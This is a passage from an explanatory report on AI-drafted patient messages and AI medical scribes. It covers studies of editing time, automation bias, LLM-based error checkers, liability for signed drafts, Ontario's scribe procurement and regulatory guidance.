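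Although these scores look poor, Gemini's draft was about as close to a clinician's reply, by this measure, as a colleague's reply would have been. Three clinicians each answered the same 40 messages, and the researchers treated each one's replies as drafts for the other two. The average edit-F1 was 0.24.

For example, one patient wrote that over-the-counter drugs weren't relieving their seasonal allergies. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which drugs the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked about fever, shortness of breath and recent medication changes, and told the patient to book an appointment. Both replies are reasonable, but neither clinician could save much work by starting from the other's reply. Models stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro now exist, but they may not score much higher unless they learn how each clinician likes to reply.

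Gemini's drafts would still need different editing from a colleague's reply. They covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, but only 20% of each draft was usable. On those averages, a clinician writing a ten-sentence reply could keep about four sentences from the draft, but would have to delete about seventeen and write six more.

### How rarely the models asked questions

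The three small models that rarely asked about symptoms when given a plain prompt also asked about medication in only 5% of their drafts, while clinicians asked about it in 30% of their replies.

But busy clinicians rarely ask questions either. The clinicians' percentages are averages over three sets of replies. For two sets, clinicians had plenty of time and filled in a form with a separate box for each kind of content, including questions. The third set contained replies that clinicians had sent to patients during ordinary work, and only 5% of these asked about symptoms and 2% about medication. The models therefore fell far short of clinicians with ample time, but not necessarily of clinicians on a normal day.

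This is also easier to fix than it seems. When the prompt listed the eight kinds of content, 26% of the small models' drafts included questions about symptoms and 13% included questions about medication.

### Nobody timed the doctors

The study received press coverage in July 2026. Dartmouth's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, states that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would writing their own. It describes the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, and Patient Care Online (2026) repeated that description.

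The study doesn't show that editing takes longer, because no clinician edited the drafts and nobody measured time. The judge estimated the edits by comparing texts, and the hospital had not used the drafts to answer patients. The announcement itself lists measuring doctors' editing time as future work.

The judge seems fairly reliable at finding matches, since it agreed with human annotators on 96% of a small test set. But the number of edits is a poor measure of how long editing takes. Deleting a sentence is quicker than writing one, and a clinician might leave in a harmless sentence that the judge counted as a deletion.

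Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the best scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in edits, relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. In the earlier example, that would take eight deletions and five additions, or 13 changes, while editing the draft would take nine. This is a 31% reduction, matching the edit-F1 of 0.31. But a clinician who started with a blank reply would have only five sentences to write and nothing to delete.

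The announcement also says that adapting the models improved their accuracy by 33%. In the paper, the 33% is a relative improvement in how well the drafts matched clinicians' replies, so it doesn't mean the drafts had a third fewer factual errors.

Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, guesses that a draft would save clinicians much time only if they had to edit less than 30% of it. He adds in the announcement that physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages, but neither figure comes from the study.

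### Scribes save minutes a day

Scribes have more time to save because a visit note takes longer to write than a portal message. In the largest comparison, Rotenstein and colleagues measured how time use changed at five US academic centers for 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe and 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patients, access to a scribe was linked to 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall. Clinicians with scribes also had about half a visit more per week.

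Their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saved more documentation time, about 27 minutes. Using the scribe more could save more time, or clinicians who benefit from it could be the ones who keep using it. At four of the five centers, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe, so those who expected to benefit may have been more likely to sign up.

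Randomized trials avoid that problem. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to write notes as usual. In another trial, clinicians started using a scribe at randomly assigned times, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

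In a non-randomized study at the University of Chicago in 2024, Pearlman, Wan and colleagues compared 125 AI scribe users with 478 non-users and adjusted for differences between the groups (*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*).

| Study | Change in time spent on notes |
|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 16.0 minutes less per eight scheduled hours |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla | 9.5% less |
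| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX Copilot | 1.7% less, which could be chance |
| Multistate trial reported by Consultant360 | 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) less per day |
| Pearlman and colleagues | 1.8 minutes (15.9%) less per appointment |

Low use may partly explain why the effects are small. In the trial of Nabla and DAX, physicians used each scribe in only about a third of visits, but the results are averages over all their visits. TechTarget points out that the savings are still well below the hour or so a day that some people claim.

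The overall evidence is uncertain. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* combined results from several studies and estimated a small reduction in documentation time, but the confidence interval ran from a large reduction to a moderate increase.

### Ninety-three seconds of editing

In a study from a Swedish healthcare provider, clinicians spent a median of 93 seconds editing each AI-drafted note (Sanmark, 2026, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*). The mean was 226 seconds because a few notes took much longer. Clinicians were no faster after their first two months with the scribe.

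The 93 seconds applies only to notes that clinicians edited inside the scribe's software. The analysis left out 138,196 notes with no recorded edits. If those counted as zero seconds, the median would be about 20 seconds. Some of the excluded notes may have needed no changes, but clinicians may have edited others in the patient record or thrown them away.

Editing time is also different from review time. The study measured editing time from the clinician's first change to the last, so a doctor who read a draft carefully for two minutes and then corrected one word would have an editing time of a few seconds. The measure also included any breaks between changes, which could stretch a brief edit to an hour. The study therefore can't show whether clinicians spent long enough checking their notes.

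In a survey, 177 regular users of an AI scribe estimated that a note took an average of 6.69 minutes without the scribe and 4.72 minutes with it. The survey included only clinicians who had used the scribe for at least three months and created more than 100 notes, so it left out people who had given up early. Some of the researchers work for the scribe's maker, though an analyst without ties to the company ran the statistics.

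### Why relief and saved time can differ

In a randomized trial of two AI scribes, physicians with DAX Copilot spent about as long on their notes as physicians without a scribe, but their task load score improved by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale. The score improved by 31.7 points with Nabla, which did save time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even when it takes as long. A clinician who doesn't have to type during the visit can also pay more attention to the patient.

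Mishuris, the senior author of the five-center study, also considers the time savings too small to fully explain changes in burnout, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found a large drop in the share of clinicians reporting burnout, from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. But that study had no comparison group, and enthusiasm for a new tool may fade.

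People are also poor at estimating time. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which the EHR's logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. But in a survey, most clinicians reported saving hours a week. The two results are not fully comparable because the survey included everyone in the pilot, while the logs covered only frequent users.

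Sanmark cites research showing that clinicians often overestimate their documentation time, sometimes by a factor of two. This can also exaggerate the time they report saving. If a note takes five minutes without a scribe and four with one, a clinician who doubles both figures will report saving two minutes instead of one.

Clinicians may also save time and feel less burdened because they have come to trust the drafts and stopped checking them. More errors would then enter the record, and neither time logs nor burnout surveys would show this.

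### When does a drafted message pay off?

A draft costs time whenever the clinician reads it, but saves time only when it is good enough to use. Suppose a clinician reads every draft, edits the usable ones and writes a reply from scratch when a draft is unusable. The clinician breaks even when:

share of usable drafts = time to read and check a draft / (time to write a reply − time to edit a usable draft)

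The Dutch study provides rough inputs for the table. Clinicians spent a median of 88 seconds writing a reply from scratch. Those who kept a fair part of the draft took 19 seconds longer to begin replying, and the table uses this as the time to read a draft. The last column adds 30 seconds for checking something in the chart that the clinician would not otherwise have looked up.

| Time to edit a usable draft | Usable drafts needed, reading only (19 seconds) | Usable drafts needed, with a chart check (49 seconds) |
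|---|---|---|
| 74 seconds (Dutch median) | Can't break even | Can't break even |
| 43 seconds (Dutch median for short drafts) | 42% | Can't break even |
| 20 seconds (invented) | 28% | 72% |

If editing takes 43 seconds, for example, each usable draft saves 88 − 43 = 45 seconds of writing, so 19/45, or 42%, of the drafts must be usable for the clinician to break even. If checking takes another 30 seconds, each draft adds 49 seconds and saves at most 45, so the clinician loses time even if every draft is usable.

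These numbers are only illustrative. The 19 seconds is a difference between two groups of replies, not a direct measurement of reading time. Short drafts also tend to answer simple messages, whose replies would take less than 88 seconds to write from scratch. Clinicians can also save time by ignoring drafts for messages that the model usually handles badly.

Still, the example shows why drafts tend to save time when clinicians check them quickly. A clinician who looked at the medication list would see the warfarin in the earlier Bactrim example, but spending half a minute on every draft could use up all the time the drafts save.

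### What if the saved minutes go to more patients?

Scribes leave more time for checking. If a clinician writes 20 notes in eight scheduled hours and saves 16 minutes of documentation, as in the five-center study, they could spend an extra 48 seconds checking each note and finish no later than before.

But the clinic may want to use the saved time for more visits. Over five such days, the clinician saves 80 minutes, enough for four more patients if each takes 20 minutes including the note. The clinician then has no extra time to check the original 100 notes and has four more to review. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as physicians reported at UC Davis, the four extra notes would add about one such draft every five weeks. The lost checking time matters more because it affects every note.

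The actual increase in visits so far is much smaller. Rotenstein and colleagues found about half an extra visit per week, on top of about 28, and estimated that this brought in an extra $167 per clinician per month. Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half their visits saw one more patient a week. Pearlman and colleagues found no change in the number of appointments.

Even so, pressure to add visits could grow. In the burnout study, clinicians with a scribe were more likely to agree that they could fit in extra patients if there was an urgent need. That could shorten the wait for patients who need care quickly, but the time used for extra appointments wouldn't be available for reviewing drafts more carefully.

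## What helps clinicians catch more errors?

In one randomized trial with planted errors, physicians reasoned better when they saw a reminder of the AI's accuracy and a color-coded rating of its advice. Researchers have tested the other automatic checkers described below only on text. Those tests show whether software can find an error, but not whether a busy clinician would act on its warning.

| Remedy | Who used it in the study | Did the study test detection of errors? |
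|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder and color-coded rating | 72 physicians | Indirectly, through diagnostic scores |
| LLM that checks draft portal replies | No reviewers | Yes, but only by the software |
| LLM that checks visit notes for missing facts | No reviewers | Yes, but only by the software |
| Links from an AI summary to its source | 46 clinicians in one study, 8 in another | No |
| Physician's own judgment before the AI's | 70 physicians | No |

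### A traffic light for AI advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) reports the trial of the color-coded rating. The same group had already found that a 20-hour course on AI did not stop physicians from following planted errors. In the new trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could read or ignore. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

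The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a rating of each recommendation as a number and a color. The trial's registration explains how the software chose the color:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averaged the three ratings.
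3. It showed red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

As a made-up example, suppose ChatGPT is usually 85% accurate. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80%, so the physician sees the color red. With an average of 90%, the physician would see orange.

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given the reminder and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same researchers, faulty advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the new gain looks substantial, although the two trials used different physicians and models.

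The 7.6 points measure the quality of diagnostic reasoning, not the share of errors that physicians caught. The same physicians saw both the reminder and the colors, so the trial can't separate their effects. A colored light might help just by making people slow down, which a third group with meaningless colors could have tested. The planned session allowed about 12 minutes per case, far longer than clinicians usually spend on a drafted message.

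### What if the rating is wrong?

An AI's bad recommendation could be more persuasive with a green light, because the physician would also see apparent agreement from three other AIs. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that when one AI system evaluates another, the two can make the same mistakes and people can trust the evaluation too much.

The trial may have understated this problem. GPT-5.1 rated advice that the researchers had altered, so it could give low ratings to statements it would not have generated itself. In a clinic, the errors would be the model's own, and it may rate them highly for the same reasons it made them. The other two models might catch some of these errors, but they can have the same gaps in knowledge.

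A simple formula shows when an imperfect warning system does more good than harm:

detection rate = s × detection with a warning + (1 − s) × detection without one

Here s is the share of errors that trigger a warning. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues offers rough inputs: medical students avoided the dangerous drug 51% of the time with no alerts, 92% with correct alerts and 22% with alerts that flagged a safe drug instead. The warnings break even when:

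s = (0.51 − 0.22) / (0.92 − 0.22) ≈ 0.41

If clinicians reacted as those students did, a checker would need to catch more than about 41% of errors to be better than no checker. The threshold could be quite different for experienced doctors, or for software that misses an error without also raising a false alarm. It also depends on what the software shows when it has no warning to give.

The traffic light has a partial safeguard. It shows green only when all three models are completely confident, and even then it keeps a standard safety warning on the screen. But such a strict rule for green could make orange the usual color, and clinicians who see orange on nearly every draft may soon ignore it, as many do with drug alerts.

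### Checking replies against a clinic's past replies

In September 2025, Chen and colleagues at Stanford described an error checker they had built for draft portal replies. They first needed a detailed list of possible errors. Physicians and researchers started with 37 kinds, and OpenAI's o3-mini proposed 13 more after examining 1,000 patient messages, along with the AI drafts and the clinicians' replies. After physician review and reorganization, the list had 59 kinds of error in five areas: clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, privacy and security, and bias. The errors include missing a need for urgent care, using another patient's data and greeting the patient by the wrong name.

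The checker then works in three steps:

1. **Retrieval:** Software searches the hospital's archive for up to five similar messages, matched by physician, department and specialty, and retrieves the clinicians' replies.
2. **Detection:** An LLM reads the new message, the draft, some chart information and the retrieved examples. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
3. **Classification:** If it finds an error, the LLM chooses the matching kinds from the list of 59.

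The retrieved replies can show how a particular clinic works. For example, a dermatology clinic might ask for a photo of any new rash before booking a visit. A draft that offers an appointment straight away would look fine on its own, but five past replies asking for a photo would show that it skips a step.

To test the checker, a physician labeled the errors in 100 drafts. The researchers compared these labels with the checker's results, with and without the retrieval step.

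| Result on 100 drafts | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's errors found, with the right label | 30 of 102 (29%) | 59 of 102 (58%) |
| Flags that did not match the physician's labels | 102 | 75 |
| Share of flags that matched | 23% | 44% |
| Drafts with exactly the same labels as the physician's | 33 | 50 |

Retrieval roughly doubled the number of errors found and reduced false alarms. But the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the physician found no errors in 43 drafts. A checker that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physician on all 43, which is more drafts than the version without retrieval agreed on.

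Even with retrieval, over half of the checker's flags did not match the physician's labels. Some of these flags may still have been useful, because when the checker found a real error but labeled it wrongly, that counted as both a miss and a false alarm. The physician could also have missed errors, and a second physician might have labeled the drafts differently. The checker often missed breaches of clinic procedures, which may be procedures that staff never wrote down, and it flagged many clear instructions as ambiguous.

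The researchers also ran the checker on 1,570 drafts. It found 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians had used and 0.69 per draft they had discarded, so clinicians seem to avoid many of the worst drafts. However, a few subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. These differences were about one percentage point or less, and clinicians had used only 132 of the drafts, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

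No clinician saw the checker's warnings while answering a patient. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) suggests that highlighting likely errors in clinical notes would reduce clinicians' mental load, but it didn't test this with clinicians either. It tested only how well models found and corrected the errors.

### Why LLM judges overlook missing facts

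The usual automatic check for visit notes is to have another LLM, called an LLM judge, compare the draft with the transcript and report any errors. Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and a copy containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202.

They tested eight versions of a standard judge on 495 of the pairs. The versions differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether it answered once or eight times. Each judge assessed the two notes in a pair separately, and the researchers calculated:

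paired score = share of pairs where the flawed note scored lower + ½ × share of ties

A judge that guessed at random would score 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on commission errors, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

A clinic has no clean copy to compare with, so the judge has to assess each note on its own. Among the judges that gave scores, the best one flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the yes-or-no judges flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

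Omissions are hard for a judge to catch because they leave no text to check. If a note says that a patient has no allergies, the judge can check that claim against the transcript and find that the patient mentioned clindamycin, an antibiotic. If the note doesn't mention allergies, nothing in it prompts the judge to look for them.

Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions, combining several answers and having software search for better prompts, but none of these methods made the standard judges reliable enough to use. Letting one judge reason at length raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, though it also improved on commission errors. These results come mainly from one family of models. A Gemini judge also did much worse on omissions than on commission errors, but one version flagged about 20% of notes that had an omission and fewer than 4% of clean notes. Better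 models may therefore reduce the problem without special methods.

### Listing the facts first

The method that helped most replaces "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions. In the fullest version:

1. An LLM lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per visit.
2. Another model removes facts that the transcript doesn't support or that repeat others, and grades the importance of the rest.
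3. A judge checks whether each remaining fact appears in the note, and the software looks again for any that seem to be missing.
4. The software flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

For the clindamycin allergy, the judge now has to answer a simple question: does the note record it?

The last step matters because an average would hide a single omission, and even one, such as a missing allergy, can be dangerous. A note that is missing one of 38 facts still contains 97% of them. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so no cutoff separates the two groups well.

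This version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. In a simpler version, the model gets a single prompt to list the facts, check them and score the note out of ten. Fox and colleagues ran this prompt three times per note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below ten. This flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes.

The simpler version catches more omissions, but its warning is only a low score, so the clinician has to find out what is wrong. The fuller version identifies the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, which a clinician can check in seconds. Rereading a whole note against the transcript could take minutes.

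Both versions usually fail when a fact missing from one section appears elsewhere in the note, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the plan. The fuller version flagged none of the 57 notes with this problem, and the single-prompt version flagged four. The fuller version is also worse than a standard judge at finding commission errors, so a clinic using it would need to run a standard judge as well.

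### What 1,000 notes would look like

Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found a verified omission in 87 of 565 notes, or 154 per 1,000. The table applies the benchmark results to 1,000 notes with that omission rate.

| Per 1,000 notes | Fuller version | Single-prompt version |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission caught | 38 | 57 |
| Notes with an omission missed | 116 | 97 |
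| False alarms among the other 846 notes | 23 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 52% |

A clinician who signs 100 notes a week would see about six flags from the fuller version or eleven from the single-prompt version. That is a small burden, and more than half of the flags would point to a real omission.

An unflagged note is not much safer than an unchecked one, though. With the fuller version, 116 of the 939 unflagged notes (12%) would still have an omission, compared with 15% of all notes before the check. Both versions also catch less than the 41% needed to break even in the earlier example. If clinicians read unflagged notes less carefully, more omissions could stay in the record with the checker than without it.

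Those numbers come from notes in which the researchers had planted one error each. When they ran both versions on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, the thresholds no longer worked. The fuller version flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The single-prompt version flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. At those rates, the fuller version would raise about 190 false alarms per 1,000 notes, and the single-prompt version about 374.

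Real notes leave out more facts than the benchmark's clean notes do, so the checker has more to flag. Some of the checker's false alarms may also be real omissions that the audit's strict standard excluded. With a new threshold chosen on the same notes, the single-prompt version flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. A clinic would probably have to set its own threshold using notes that someone had already checked.

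The method also needs the transcript, so a clinic that deletes transcripts would have to run the check before deleting them. The check can't recover a fact that nobody said aloud or that the microphone missed.

### Links to the source, and shorter drafts

Another approach is to make checking faster. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes software that lets a clinician click on any sentence in an AI summary of a patient's chart to open the original note, with the closest matching sentence highlighted. Forty-six clinicians, including medical students, tried it on invented charts and rated its usability 86 out of 100 on average. Several said it made checking easier, but the researchers did not measure checking time or how many errors the clinicians found.

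The software matches sentences by how similar they are in meaning, without checking that they agree. It could therefore link "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus", because the two sentences are nearly the same. Clicking the link would reveal the contradiction, but a clinician who takes the link itself as proof would miss it. Links also don't help with omissions, because a sentence missing from the draft has no link.

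In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, sometimes with an AI summary that listed its sources. They took 9.5 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.3 without it, and answered about 87% of the questions correctly with it and 88% without it. Neither difference was significant. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. They valued the references, but some disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them.

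Both studies covered summaries of old records, not notes of a visit the clinician had just finished. Links from a visit note to its transcript might help more, because the chart usually can't show what the patient said that day.

Shorter drafts would take less time to check, but they could make omissions harder to judge. A visit can contain nearly 40 facts worth listing, so a short note has to leave some out, and the reviewer has to decide which omissions are mistakes. Clinicians could also edit drafts by giving the model instructions. Sharma and colleagues found that this took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors.

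### Should the clinician or the AI go first?

If seeing an AI's answer pulls clinicians toward it, asking them to decide first might protect them. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using AI in a randomized trial with 70 US physicians. One group consulted a customized GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other wrote down their own answers first, then gave them to the model, which offered its own assessment, compared the two and criticized both.

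The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the physician-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The physician-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's response.

Going first may still offer protection despite this result. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so staying close to its answers was a good strategy. An independent judgment should help when the AI is wrong, but measuring that benefit would take a trial with planted errors.

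The physician-first results also support having AI check the clinician's work instead of the reverse. After the model's critique, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced the model's assessment, even though the researchers had told the model to analyze each case before considering them. Sending the model the case alone, and the physician's answers only afterward, would probably reduce this influence.

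*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* proposes a similar role for LLMs in documentation, helping clinicians review and improve notes they wrote themselves. Clinicians would then lose much of the time that a scribe saves. Their own notes also have many omissions, so the LLM would need to be good at finding them, which is what standard LLM judges do worst.

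### Asking the person who was there

A less demanding option is to keep the AI draft but have the software prompt the clinician about gaps. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model uses the transcript and the draft note to generate the one question for the clinician that would most improve the note's completeness. The questions start with broad gaps, such as a missing section, then move to details such as a dose or the affected side of the body. They must not repeat earlier questions or introduce drug names that appear in neither the transcript nor the draft, and the model can also generate no question.

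Clinicians could fix omissions much more easily if the model asked them about possible gaps in its draft. They would only have to answer a question about an allergy the patient mentioned, ideally while they still remember the visit clearly, rather than recall it unprompted. But the model has to notice the gap first, and it could miss the same facts that LLM judges miss. Busy clinicians might also dismiss the questions, especially if many are trivial.

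Patients can also help, as those who reported errors to Healthwatch England did, because they know what they said and what has happened to them. If the microphone missed an answer, a patient could correct the note, which no check against the transcript can do. Patients are less able to judge whether a drug is safe or an examination finding is right. If they see the note only after sign-off, another clinician may already have relied on it.

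## Who is responsible when a reviewed draft is wrong?

The clinician who signs a draft is usually responsible for any mistakes left in it. The hospital can be liable too, and the vendor may have obligations under its contract. There appear to be no public court rulings yet about an error in an AI-drafted note or message. Official rules and guidance in Australia, England and the United States rely on clinicians to check AI output, but none of those described below requires anyone to measure how many errors clinicians catch.

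### What a signature does

Once a clinician signs an AI-written note, it becomes the clinician's own account of the visit, and other staff act on it. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), clinicians remain responsible for the quality and accuracy of whatever an AI scribe adds to the record. Healthcare Dive reports that US clinicians are also responsible for mistakes in their notes, whether or not they used AI to write the notes.

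In an example from Alberta Doctors' Digest's *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes* (2025), a patient describes pain in the right knee, but the scribe's note says the left, and the mistake spreads to an X-ray request and a surgical referral. The doctor is responsible for the note once they sign it, but to win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that the clinician's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused an injury. If the X-ray technician asks which knee hurts and corrects the request, the patient has little basis for a claim.

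Hospitals can also be liable. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes the law on AI products as "complex and largely uncharted". An NHS trust, which runs hospitals, or a primary care provider may have a non-delegable duty to its patients, meaning it stays responsible for their care even when someone else provides it. If nobody else is clearly liable, or the scribe's supplier lacks enough coverage to pay, the claim may fall on the trust. The trust could then take legal action against the supplier, so the contract between them is important.

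### Lawsuits so far

Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes in 2026. Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer it interviewed, cautions that some may still exist, because such cases take a long time to move through the courts. A patient harmed by a wrong note may also never learn that an AI drafted it.

The scribe lawsuits that have become public are about privacy, not the accuracy of notes. In April 2026, patients sued two California health systems, alleging that the systems had recorded visits with Abridge's scribe without consent (Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*). In November, a mother sued a children's hospital in Ohio over recordings of her children's visits. She alleges that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts and used data from visits to improve its models, according to the National Law Review's *The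 Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*.

A Florida man is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that he says nearly killed him, according to WCBI's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Because he got the advice directly from the chatbot, the case is unlikely to settle how much responsibility a developer still has after a clinician approves the output.

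### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

Clinicians often have little say in which scribe they use. In the Canadian province of Ontario, the procurement agency Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors whose scribes doctors and other health professionals can buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how it tested them:

1. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations.
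2. The vendors ran the recordings through their own scribes and submitted the notes.
3. Medical professionals from two provincial health organizations judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

All 20 approved vendors submitted notes with inaccuracies.

| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 (85%) |
| Missed some or all of the mental health issues in both tests | 6 (30%) |
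| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 (60%) |
| Invented information or additions to the treatment plan | 9 (45%) |

Some notes included blood tests, a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody in the recording had mentioned.

These figures count vendors and come from two recordings, so they don't show how often a scribe makes mistakes in ordinary visits. The test may also have been too easy on the vendors. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

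Accuracy hardly affected which vendors won approval. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would still have won approval with 393 if it had scored zero for accuracy.

The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight in future purchases. Supply Ontario said the existing balance was appropriate but agreed to set minimum scores. Doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the bigger problem was how much the agency relied on vendors' unverified claims about their products.

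The minister responsible replied that the errors arose while officials were evaluating the scribes, not during appointments (Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is true of these errors, but the province then approved the products that made them. Officials also pointed out that doctors must review the notes, and that nobody had reported harm to patients of the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes (Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*). The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because someone has to notice an error and connect it to the scribe before reporting it.

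In effect, the province was relying on doctors to catch errors that its own test had let through. The auditor found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario agreed to explore requiring this. A confirmation button would record the doctor's claim to have read the note, which could matter in court, but a doctor can click it without noticing that the note names the wrong drug.

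### What the official rules require

The Australian and NHS England guidance covers AI scribes. The California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024) covers AI-written messages to patients. The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that suggests diagnoses or treatments.

| Source | What the clinician has to do | Evidence required that review works |
|---|---|---|
| Australian commission | Review every scribe output for accuracy and quality | None, though clinics should regularly review the scribe's performance |
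| AB 3030 | Read and review a message before it can go out without an AI disclaimer | None |
| FDA | No direct duty; the software must let the clinician review the basis for its advice | Sometimes usability testing by the developer |
| NHS England | Review and approve output before anyone acts on it | Ongoing audits of documentation, but no measured detection rate |

Australia's commission tells clinicians to review the draft, ideally as soon as the visit ends, and to look for hallucinations, missing information, excessive summarizing and bias. It warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept an AI scribe's output as accurate and complete. It also acknowledges a lack of rigorous evidence on scribes' safety and performance.

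The commission mainly responds to automation bias by asking clinicians to review everything, but automation bias makes people review badly. It also asks clinicians to note good and bad drafts, discuss them with colleagues and report near misses. That could expose a scribe's recurring faults, but only those that clinicians have noticed.

In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must state that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024) notes that the law exempts messages about appointments or bills, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

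The draft reply in the earlier Bactrim example would need a disclaimer if the clinic sent it automatically, but the same dangerous reply could go out without one if a clinician read it, overlooked the patient's warfarin and sent it. LexBlog describes a concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and urges health care organizations to keep review from becoming a rubber stamp.

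The exemption is reasonable, since a disclaimer would be misleading on a reply that a doctor had carefully rewritten. It also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each draft. But it makes poor review hard for outsiders to detect. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2024) of an earlier version of the bill, the Medical Board of California expected enforcement costs to come from complaints. But a patient who doesn't know that AI drafted a message is unlikely to complain that nobody checked it properly.

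Decision support software is not legally a medical device, and so falls outside the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing patient information.

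Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning. Less urgent drug advice can pass, as in the FDA's example of software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Naming a single drug fails another of the four criteria, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three.

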